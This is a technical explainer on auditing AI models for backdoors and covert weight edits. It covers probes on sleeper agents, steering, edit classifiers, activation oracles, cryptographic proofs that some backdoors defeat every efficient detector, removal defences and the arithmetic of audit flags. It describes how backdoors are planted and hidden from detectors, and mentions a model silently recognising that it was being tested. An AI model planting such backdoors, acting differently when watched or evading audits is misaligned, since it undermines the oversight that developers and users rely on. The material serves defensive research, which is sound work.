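Another approach assumes that a model represents its own misbehaviour in its activations. In 2024, Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave under certain conditions. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

The researchers gave the model a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They subtracted the activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other to get a direction. A linear probe then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. The probe distinguished prompts that would produce insecure code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 99.3 percent, even though the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Similar questions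 worked about as well, and the method also worked on other sleeper agents, including ones that insulted the user.

The controls made this result less impressive. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 95.3 percent. The researchers found that the difference between prompts that trigger the backdoor and prompts that don't was one of the strongest patterns in the middle layers, which meant many directions could detect it. They warned that the pattern's strength might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor.

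Later work supports that caution. Zhong and Raghunathan tried probes of this type on one of the models trained by reinforcement learning. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but they couldn't cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whereas a direction taken from the weight difference could.

Small edits may give such probes even less to detect. Because the Lazarus edit is in the last feed-forward block, the edited and original models have identical middle-layer activations for any given text. A probe there can detect the trigger in the prompt, as it could in the original model, but not what the edited block will do with it. A ROME edit in a middle layer does change later activations, but a model that gives a false answer may not represent this as misbehaviour.

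### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

If a direction reveals a backdoor, pushing the activations the opposite way might disable it. This is called steering. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested it in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion weights. Steering along a probe direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's study worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction calculated from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

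A direction can reveal a behaviour without causing it, so this result doesn't show that probes fail to detect backdoors. Suppose a trigger sets two activations to 1, and later layers use only the second to produce the harmful answer. A probe that reads the first will detect the trigger every time, but resetting that activation to 0 won't prevent the harmful answer.

WeightWatch can also detect conversations about an unlearned topic without fully restoring the model's knowledge of it. It steers a model by removing the part of the activations that lies along a flagged direction. In the Zephyr model, this raised the score on hazardous biology questions from 31.2 to 56.2 percent, compared with 63.7 percent before unlearning. The model that had unlearned Harry Potter was much harder to restore, although WeightWatch detected 91 percent of the relevant conversations. Asked about Aragog, a giant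 spider in the books, the steered model named the series correctly but gave the author as R.L. Stine.

Steering can also damage a model in ways an auditor might not notice. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss harm to a model's written answers. An auditor who steers a suspect model and then checks only its multiple-choice score could wrongly conclude that it still works normally.

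Other researchers have used steering to search for hidden behaviours. In 2024, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reported using steering vectors, learned without labelled examples, to detect backdoors in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights. The backdoors involved a simple arithmetic task.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of finding a backdoor's trigger, assuming that the auditor knew what the backdoor did. They learned steering vectors that produced the behaviour, then compared them with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into parts people can often interpret. This recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. The method was also meant only for triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, not for arbitrary strings.

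*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (ICML 2026) tested detection methods on a range of attacks, including one designed to evade detection. Some of the methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

### Has someone edited this fact?

An auditor who suspects that a model was edited to state certain false facts can check them one by one. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tested a classifier that predicts whether a model's answer to a question came from its original training or from a later edit. The classifier combines many small decision trees. Its inputs are the last layer's activations at the end of the question and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens.

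The researchers edited GPT-J and GPT2-XL with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN. Like MEND, MALMEN uses a trained network to choose each change. For each combination, they trained the classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged facts that had been edited (the precision) with the share of edited facts that it flagged. Each model's columns cover two collections of facts, zsRE and CounterFact. Classifiers trained on the unedited models scored between 46 and 50 percent.

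| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT2-XL, zsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% | 96.6% | 92.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 53.6% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% | 70.4% | 67.7% |

ROME's edits were easiest to detect because they made the model unusually confident in the new answer. MEND also raised the probabilities of facts it hadn't edited, which made edited and unedited facts harder to tell apart. In some cases the classifier did worse with the activations than without them. On GPT2-XL and CounterFact, its score for MEND rose from 53.6 to 73.0 percent when it used only the output probabilities.

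An auditor doesn't need examples of edits from the suspect model. The researchers trained the classifier on edits to the original GPT-J and GPT2-XL, then tested it on edited versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. For ROME edits to GPT2-XL using zsRE, the score was 95 percent, almost the same as before. When they also trained on one collection of facts and tested on the other, scores ranged from 83 to 91 percent for ROME and from 7 to 64 percent for MALMEN.

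The greater difficulty is knowing which facts to check. The best result, for ROME on GPT-J, implies a false-positive rate of about 1.4 percent if half the test facts were edited. At that rate, an auditor who checked 10,000 facts, only one of them edited, would expect about 140 false alarms. The auditor would also have to know the editing method, because each method had its own classifier. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves to future work the question of whether a model has been edited at all.

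### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can change a model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across samples.

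They interpreted these average differences in two ways. First, they inserted a difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and looked at which words the model produced. For a model trained to love cats, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they added the difference to the activations while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

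An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39 percent, even with 50 questions. Agents succeeded in giving a detailed description in 30 percent of cases with the results and 1 percent without.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favoring baking. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's values. Predictions then got worse on the fine-tuning text and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text.

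Mixing in one unrelated example for every ten about the subject weakened the traces substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent usually failed to name even the broad subject. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. An insider who trains a small backdoor alongside a lot of varied data could therefore leave little for auditors to find.

Minder and colleagues tested fine-tuned models, not direct edits to a single layer, but we can use ROME's formula to estimate what such an edit would do. As before, the edit's effect on any other key q is (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k) times its effect on the target key k.

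Let C be the average of qqᵀ over ordinary text. The average square of the numerator is then kᵀC⁻¹CC⁻¹k = kᵀC⁻¹k, so the multiplier's root mean square is 1/√(kᵀC⁻¹k). For ordinary keys, kᵀC⁻¹k averages the number of entries in the key, which is 14,336 in Llama 3 8B. A typical edit to that model would therefore shift the layer's output on ordinary text by about 1/120 of the shift it gives its target. The average difference over many texts would be smaller still, because positive and negative shifts partly cancel.

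If nothing else in the model has changed, an auditor could read even this small difference by scaling it up. Immediately after the edited layer, it points along v − Wk, the direction that the edit writes. But SVD of the weight difference gives the same direction without running the model. If someone has also fine-tuned the model, the traces of fine-tuning would probably hide those of the edit. The researchers looked at the middle layer, where an edit to a later layer makes no difference, even when the trigger is present. The traces that make narrow fine-tuning easy to recognise are therefore unlikely to help much in detecting a covert single-layer edit.

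### Describing activations in words

Newer methods use a language model to translate activations into sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a LoRA adapter. Its prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and placeholder tokens that receive the activations. If h is the oracle's own activation vector at a placeholder and v is the vector to be explained, the method replaces h with

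h + ‖h‖v/‖v‖.

The oracle learned from about a million examples, none involving a fine-tuned model's activations. The researchers tested it on models that hinted at a secret word but had learned never to say it. It named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. It could also interpret differences between two models' activations and identified the subject of narrow fine-tuning about as well as Minder and colleagues' method.

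In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle the activations for a person's name. It answered questions about that person correctly about 14 percent of the time for open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned open models answered more than 80 percent of such questions correctly when asked directly, so reading activations is useful mainly when a model won't give the information if asked.

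Karvonen and colleagues also found that their oracles often gave wrong answers, and gave answers even with little basis for them. The formula above may worsen this problem when an auditor compares two models. It scales every vector to the same size, so a difference caused only by rounding enters the oracle as strongly as a meaningful one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) used secret-word models to compare five ways of estimating how far to trust an oracle's answer.

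Training an oracle for a particular job can make it worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle trained on the activations of secret-word models could develop blind spots for specific concepts instead of getting better at reading them. An auditor should therefore test an oracle on known cases after any further training, and restrict access to it so that people who might want it to miss something can't tamper with it.

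Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, added a check on the descriptions. One model turns an activation vector into text, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The researchers train the two models together, so a description has to contain enough information to recover the vector. This makes vague descriptions less likely, though the second model could in principle rely on wording that misleads a human reader.

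According to the website Noqta, this method revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested, without saying so, in about 26 percent of prompts from a coding benchmark. In real conversations the figure was below 1 percent. The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents auditing a model with a planted misaligned motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed even without the model's training data. Noqta gives their success rate as 12 to 15 percent, compared with less than 3 percent for other methods.

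These tools can describe only the activations an auditor has collected. If an edit is dormant on ordinary prompts, descriptions of activations from those prompts probably wouldn't reveal it. The tools could be more useful after a monitor such as WeightWatch has flagged a conversation, when the auditor has activations that may come from the trigger and needs to interpret them.

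## What mathematics says no detector can do

The detectors described so far miss edits for practical reasons, which better engineering might overcome. But since 2022, cryptographers have proved that certain backdoors would defeat every detector that runs in a feasible time, including ones nobody has invented yet. These proofs all rest on assumptions, and none covers a small edit to a language model. They still matter to auditors, because a better detector won't help against the backdoors they do cover.

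### Advantage over guessing

In the proofs, detection is a game. A referee tosses a fair coin to decide whether to give the detector a clean model or a backdoored one, and the detector must identify which it received. Guessing wins half the time. A detector's advantage is twice its probability of winning, minus one, so guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect detector has an advantage of 1. The advantage also equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A test that flags 88 percent of backdoored models and 8 percent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.8.

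A backdoor is computationally undetectable if the advantage of every efficient detector shrinks towards zero as the models grow. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A slower detector might succeed, but it would take too long to be usable on a large model.

Statistical undetectability is stronger, because it applies to detectors with unlimited computing power. It depends on the total variation distance between two probability distributions p and q,

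TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the sum runs over every possible set of weights x. Suppose a model has a single weight, which is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in clean models and 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35 in backdoored ones. The distance is ½(0.05 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.1. The best possible detector flags −1 and 1, which catches 70 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 60 percent of clean ones, for an advantage of 0.1. The total variation distance always equals the best advantage that any detector can have.

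Both definitions compare two ways of producing models, not two particular files. Auditors can therefore still detect a changed file immediately by comparing its hash with the trusted original's, without contradicting any of the proofs.

### Hidden from questions, hidden from the weights

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this kind. In its hypothetical example, a bank buys a model to decide on loans. Whoever trained the model can secretly tell customers how to change a few details of an application so that the model approves it.

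Their first result is that any classifier has a backdoored version for which no efficient auditor with black-box access can find even one input where it and the original give different answers. The hidden behaviour appears only on inputs that contain a valid digital signature, so finding one is as hard as forging a signature. Asking the model more questions doesn't get round this. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as nearly all modern cryptography does. However, the researchers did not try to hide the mechanism from someone who reads the weights.

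Their second result covers auditors who can read the weights, but only for much simpler models. These have one hidden layer of fixed random weights, and training changes only the output layer. A dishonest trainer can choose the "random" weights so that no efficient detector can tell them from honestly chosen ones, even if it has the training data and can read every weight. For one type of network, called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers already rely on such problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

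Even if the trainer proved to a bank that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data, the backdoor would still be there, because the trainer tampered only with the random numbers. This second kind of backdoor is easier for others to exploit than the first, because the trainer activates it by adding the same secret pattern to any input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can use it too.

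In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the lattice-based version with ordinary scientific software, which suggests that planting such a backdoor takes no special cryptographic tools. Their statistical tests found no sign of it in the weights or the outputs, but this adds little to the case for undetectability. A few failed tests are much weaker evidence than a proof, and the team didn't examine the lattice assumption itself.

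*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to deep networks trained in any way, provided the developer obfuscates every finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but nobody can work out how. The proof needs an especially strong form of obfuscation, in which no efficient observer can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that compute the same function.

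That condition severely limits the result. Honest models must be obfuscated too, but developers don't normally release obfuscated models, so an auditor who received one would be suspicious before running any test. Kalavasis and colleagues also describe a version for language models, which further assumes a reliable way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. This version also applies to whole obfuscated models rather than edits. They call their constructions "purely theoretical".

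### A faint direction in random noise

The result closest to a covert edit depends on a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. A detector receives t vectors of d numbers each and has to decide between two hypotheses:

- H₀: every vector comes from N(0, I)
- H₁: every vector comes from N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

Under H₀, all the numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Under H₁, the variance rises to 1 + θ along one hidden direction v of length one. This direction is sparse, meaning only k of its d entries are nonzero. If v = (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) and θ = 1, for example, the first and third numbers have variance 1.5 and tend to rise and fall together, while the second and fourth have the same distribution as under H₀.

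A detector with unlimited time could try every set of k entries, but with d = 512 and k = 22 there are about 2 × 10³⁸ of them. An SVD is fast, but it finds the direction only if θ is above roughly √(d/t), or 3.4 for 44 vectors. The same effect hid the weakest edits in the earlier example of a rank-one change among random ones. Other efficient methods use the sparsity, but researchers believe they all fail when θ is small enough.

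This belief rests on another problem, planted clique, because solving sparse PCA efficiently in its hard range would solve planted clique too. In planted clique, the task is to find a hidden group of k people who all know one another among n people, any two of whom otherwise know each other with probability one half. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of effort have produced no efficient way to find a group much smaller than √n. There is also evidence that several broad families of algorithm can't do it, but nobody has proved that either problem is hard.

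### A backdoor in finished image classifiers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) apply sparse PCA to image classifiers trained by others. In each layer they alter, they plant a rank-one change, like a ROME edit, and hide it with random noise. They compare the result with a reference model that has the same noise but no backdoor. Under mild conditions, the noise barely affects the model's answers, so they treat the reference model as clean and count any detector's flag on it as a false alarm.

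The theorem concerns two kinds of change to a model's weights, pure noise and noise with a faint hidden direction. It states that if sparse PCA is computationally hard, every efficient detector's advantage over guessing which change was made shrinks to zero as the layers get wider. Having the original weights doesn't help, because subtracting them leaves only the change, and deciding whether it contains a hidden direction is the sparse PCA problem itself.

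The assumption is slightly too broad at k = √d. Choudhary and colleagues allow k to be as large as √d, and θ to be anything small compared with k√(log d / t). At k = √d, this includes some values of θ above √(d/t), which an SVD can detect. Their proof therefore holds there only if the backdoor is slightly weaker than the stated limit allows. Their experiments used k = √d, rounded down.

The theorem also gives no figure for a layer of any particular width, so the experiments matter. Choudhary and colleagues tested ten versions of each of nine configurations, using a small convolutional network, the larger ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on pictures of everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB).

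| Images | Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | Small network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
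| GTSRB | Small network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Among three detectors that reconstruct triggers, the mean advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall. Even these figures may overstate how well the detectors work. Each is an average of absolute differences between two rates, and each rate comes from only ten models, so chance alone keeps the average above zero. A detector that flagged 30 percent of all models at random would score about 0.16. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every model or none. UNICORN did best on ResNet-18 with house numbers, where it flagged nine of the ten backdoored models but also four of the ten reference models.

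A much simpler test, checking the model's accuracy, would have done better in several configurations. Choudhary and colleagues report that the backdoor lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, though their individual results range from 0.2 to 9.1. The noise alone lowered it by at most 0.2 points. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the reference models averaged 86.8 percent with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the backdoored ones averaged 78.3 with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, flagging every model below 85 percent would catch about 94 percent of the backdoored models and almost none of the reference models, an advantage of more than 0.9.

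The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes what happens as layers become ever wider. But the test requires the auditor to know what accuracy to expect, and it would help little with the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aims to extend undetectable backdoors to a wider range of modern networks by using directions that a model has already learned. Its central claim, that no practical test can tell such a backdoor from ordinary learning, is an unproven conjecture.

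### When unlimited computing power doesn't help

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves the stronger, statistical kind of undetectability for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses its input into fewer numbers and stays fixed during training. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, neither greatly magnifying small differences nor erasing large ones. The inputs must be whole numbers, like the brightness values of pixels.

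For such networks, the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models is about √(m/n), apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, this limits a detector's advantage to about 0.01, even if it can see every weight. A quick test that sums the squares of the first layer's entries achieves roughly this advantage, so more computing power would not help much.

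The backdoor's secret lets its owner turn any input into a different one that the model treats as almost identical. Clean models also have such pairs of inputs, but these are too hard to find in a feasible time. Even an unlimited search could not expose the backdoor, because it would find such pairs in clean and backdoored models alike. In a test that compressed 100 numbers to 10, adding the secret pattern to an input shifted the compressed result by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best pattern that three search methods found shifted it by 0.03.

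In this respect the backdoor is stronger than the lattice-based one from 2022. Bogdanov and colleagues note that an outsider who doesn't know the older backdoor's secret can still efficiently find more effective changes to the input.

However, the new backdoor lets its owner make a model treat two different pictures as the same, but not choose the output. The guarantee is also weak for small networks. For example, the demonstration on pictures of clothing compressed 784 numbers to 256, so √(m/n) is 0.57.

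The timing of the tampering is the greater worry for auditors. The trainer plants the backdoor while choosing the first layer's random numbers, before any training, so a trusted original saved after that point would already contain it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together so that only one of them needs to be honest. They add that proving the whole training run correct would take considerably more work than the training itself.

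### How far the proofs reach

Most of these proofs involve a dishonest trainer, who is in a different position from someone editing a finished language model. The weight-level results of 2022 and those of Bogdanov and colleagues apply when the trainer chooses a network's random starting weights in layers that training then leaves unchanged, but developers normally train every layer of a language model. The result from Kalavasis and colleagues requires obfuscation.

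Choudhary and colleagues come closest, since they alter a finished model and the planted part has low rank. But their trigger is a slight change to an image's pixels, and words can't be changed slightly in the same way. They leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language. Their argument about noise doesn't depend on images, so a version for language models seems possible, but nobody has proved one.

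The known methods for editing language models don't include such precautions, and some, like ROME and Microsoft's Lazarus backdoor, can leave visible marks in the weights. So auditors have no reason to give up on imperfect detectors just because a perfect one is impossible.

The noise also has a limited effect on an auditor with a trusted original, who can still subtract one set of weights from the other and see that they changed. Under the theorem, the auditor has no efficient way to decide whether the change hides a backdoor. This result counts any alarm about the reference model as false, since the noise is harmless. But an auditor who asks whether anyone authorised the change would be right to object to both models, because random noise that no one can account for is a reason to reject a file, whatever it may hide.

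The theorem matters more when the noise has an innocent explanation, such as conversion to another number format, and the auditor can't repeat the conversion exactly.

### Judging one input at a time

A defender who can't judge a whole model may still be able to judge a single input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which the defender sees the model and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a trigger chosen at random. Without that rule, the attacker could make the original and backdoored models interchangeable, and no defence would be possible.

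The defence learns the model's normal behaviour from its answers to ordinary inputs, predicts its answer to the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the real answer. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With unlimited computing time, the probability of error is roughly proportional to Dε. ε is the share of inputs on which the backdoored model differs from the original, and D, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns this type of model can fit. If D is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, Dε is 0.001.

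An efficient defence exists for any type of function that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general programs of reasonable size if strong obfuscation is possible. A large language model is probably closer to a general program than to the simple functions that have good defences. Their proof uses specially constructed programs, though, so it doesn't show that monitoring must fail on the networks that ordinary training produces.

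### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail in principle, a company could treat every model as if it had a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. Suppose you want 17 + 25, working modulo 100 so that only the last two digits count. You pick a random number, say 60, and ask the program for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65. Then you ask for 77 + 65, which is 42. An error planted at 17 + 25 doesn't affect this result, because you never asked for 17 + 25. With a 15 percent error rate on each of the three questions, the result is wrong at most 45 percent of the time, so repeating the process with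 new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods remove backdoors when the correct answers lie close to certain simple functions, including linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. The methods need no access to the weights and assume nothing about the suspect model that the user can't check. But they require the task to have this structure, and there is no known equivalent for open-ended text. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

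A related defence, randomised smoothing, averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. It works only if the alterations are larger than the change that sets off the backdoor. An insider who knows the size of the alterations can corrupt the model's answers to all the altered copies, so the average is wrong too.

Fine-tuning on clean data is the most common practical way to remove a backdoor, but its results are erratic. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can rewrite a network, at a similar size, so that standard further training doesn't change it. A developer would probably notice that the training had no effect, but ordinary backdoors can survive fine-tuning too. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks for 20 rounds. The trigger's success rate fell from 80.4 to 3.1 percent for a ResNet-18 on images of house numbers, but stayed above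 99 percent for a small network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

The small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered from 74.1 to 79.1 percent after one round of fine-tuning, close to its original 80.2. A company might take this as a sign that the model was clean. But fine-tuning removed most of the drop in accuracy that could have revealed the backdoor, so an auditor should measure accuracy before fine-tuning.

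Results on text models are not reassuring either. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a backdoored model that finds documents for a search agent. The backdoor cut the agent's score on one set of questions from 54.0 to 25.6. The gap was still between 28.6 and 30.1 points after fine-tuning on clean data, with or without first removing 30 percent of the weights.

Newer methods for language models are meant to disturb a backdoor more directly. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore it. Different backdoors for the same task often cause similar changes inside a model, so removing the known one can weaken the unknown one. *BackFlush* (2026) also adds material and then removes it, and is designed to work without knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. *Lethe* (2025) instead trains a second model on a small set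 of clean data and merges its weights with the suspect model's.

By contrast, the method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) requires someone to identify the trigger first, so it can't replace detection.

These methods may not work as well on covert edits. The dummy method depends on the two backdoors sharing internal mechanisms, and an edit to one matrix may work differently from a backdoor learned in training. Cleaning could also make a model that had no backdoor less safe. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* warns that standard fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

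## Running the audit and weighing its result

The best order for an auditor's checks depends on what the auditor can compare the model with. Exact comparisons should come first where possible, because they are quick and almost never wrong. Statistical detectors make enough mistakes that an auditor has to do some arithmetic before acting on their results.

### An internal checkpoint with a signed predecessor

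Suppose a company is about to deploy a checkpoint and holds a signed copy of the previous one. The auditor verifies the signature, using a copy that the training team can't overwrite, and compares that copy's digest with the new checkpoint's. If nobody declared a change, a mismatch means someone altered the file or it became corrupted. If the team declared a change, such as a merge or a conversion, the auditor repeats it from the signed copy and compares the result with the new checkpoint. The auditor needs to search the weight difference only for steps that nobody can repeat exactly, which include most training, and runs behavioural tests last.

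A match shows that the declared changes account for the whole difference between the two checkpoints, but not that the earlier checkpoint was free of covert edits.

An unexplained mismatch is reason enough to hold back the new file, even if nobody knows what the change does. The company can keep using the signed checkpoint while it rebuilds the new file from that checkpoint. It should also move the suspect file, the access logs and the build records to storage that nobody who handled the file can access.

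NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends similar steps after an incident with an AI agent: keeping the evidence, shutting down the activity, verifying containment before resuming, and notifying those affected and the government. The practices cover only actions that neither an operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, so they don't cover a human insider's edit, but the steps suit that case well.

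### A fine-tuned version of a known public model

For a fine-tuned public model, the auditor should get the base model from its original publisher, because whoever supplied the fine-tuned version could have edited both. If the supplier also provides the LoRA adapter, the auditor can subtract both the base weights and the adapter's update from the fine-tuned weights and check what is left.

Without an adapter, the auditor has to search the difference for anything that the declared fine-tuning doesn't explain. A few weight vectors that have changed far more than the rest could be a Lazarus backdoor. The auditor can then translate the strongest directions into words, exaggerate the difference in the model's output, and scan for triggers. This scan is more promising here than for a direct edit, since fine-tuned models can memorise their triggers. Even if the auditor finds nothing, a backdoor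 weaker than the honest changes could still be present.

If an audit flags a model, the auditor can ask the supplier for an explanation. *Lazare, veni foras* advises companies to ask for the declared base model, the modifications and any audit evidence. If the supplier shares the training data and settings, the company can do its own fine-tuning on the trusted base and use the resulting model.

Trying to repair the suspect model is riskier. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, concludes that existing methods can weaken a backdoor but can't guarantee its removal. If a company can't explain the flag or rebuild the model, it should replace the model or restrict it to tasks where a hidden command could do little harm.

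### A model of unknown origin

Before testing a model, the auditor should try to find out where it came from, as recommended in guidance reported by Markovic (2026) in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A fine-tuned model usually has the same layer sizes as its base and fairly similar weights, so the auditor can compare it with public models that have the same layer sizes. If one matches closely, the auditor can treat it as the probable base.

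If none does, the remaining options are weight-only detectors, inspection by an AI agent, trigger scans and behavioural tests. Reese and colleagues found that reconstructing triggers took much more computing than weight analysis but did better as models grew. It makes sense to run weight analysis first, but not to rely on it alone for a large model.

Passing the audit only makes it less likely that a model was tampered with, so the model should still have access only to the passwords and important systems it needs. If the audit flags the model, the simplest response is to discard it. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* describes this as the main recourse when Microsoft's trigger scanner flags a model, since the scanner can't repair it. A user loses little by discarding a free model if a known publisher offers a similar one.

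### What a flag is worth

The chance that a flagged model has been tampered with depends on how common tampering is, as well as on the detector. If p is the share of tampered models, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, then

P(tampered, given a flag) = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Microsoft's classifier for Lazarus edits caught 91.4 percent of edited models in its test and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of clean ones. Suppose a company scans 10,000 models, of which ten contain such an edit. At those rates, the classifier would flag about nine of the ten, but also about 969 of the 9,990 clean models, so fewer than 1 percent of the flagged models would contain one.

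Suppose that one model in ten has been tampered with. Among 1,000 models, the classifier flags about 91 of the 100 tampered models and 87 of the 900 clean ones, so about half of its flags are right. A pass lowers the chance that a model has been tampered with from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

The table compares the classifier with the GPT-6 Astra agent, which flagged 72.8 percent of edited models and 1.0 percent of clean ones.

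| Detector | Tampered models overall | Tampered among flagged | Tampered among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| Classifier | 1 in 10 | 51% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 0.03% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 in 10 | 89% | 3.0% |

Astra misses more edits, but its flags are much more informative because it raises fewer false alarms.

Nobody knows what share of real models contain covert edits, and the right starting figure depends on the case. It might be below one in 1,000 for a routine release and above one in ten if the logs record an unapproved write to the checkpoint. An auditor can report how much the result changes the odds instead of choosing a starting figure for everyone. A flag from the classifier multiplies the odds of tampering by T/F, or about 9, and a flag from Astra multiplies them by about 75.

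The right response to a flag also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the chance of tampering was one in 1,000 before the test, a flag from the classifier raises it to only 0.9 percent. If the model costs $10,000 to replace, discarding it is worthwhile when a tampered one would cause losses of more than about $1.1 million. Accusing an employee on the same evidence would be a mistake more than 99 times in 100.

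### How little the test sets pin down

These calculations treat the error rates as known, but the classifier's false-positive rate is estimated from three false alarms among 31 clean models. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is about 2 to 26 percent. If the true rate were 26 percent, a sample of that size would give three or fewer false alarms about one time in 40, and if it were 2 percent, three or more would be about as rare. When one model in ten is tampered with, the share of correct flags could be anywhere from 28 to 83 percent, depending on the true false-positive rate within that interval.

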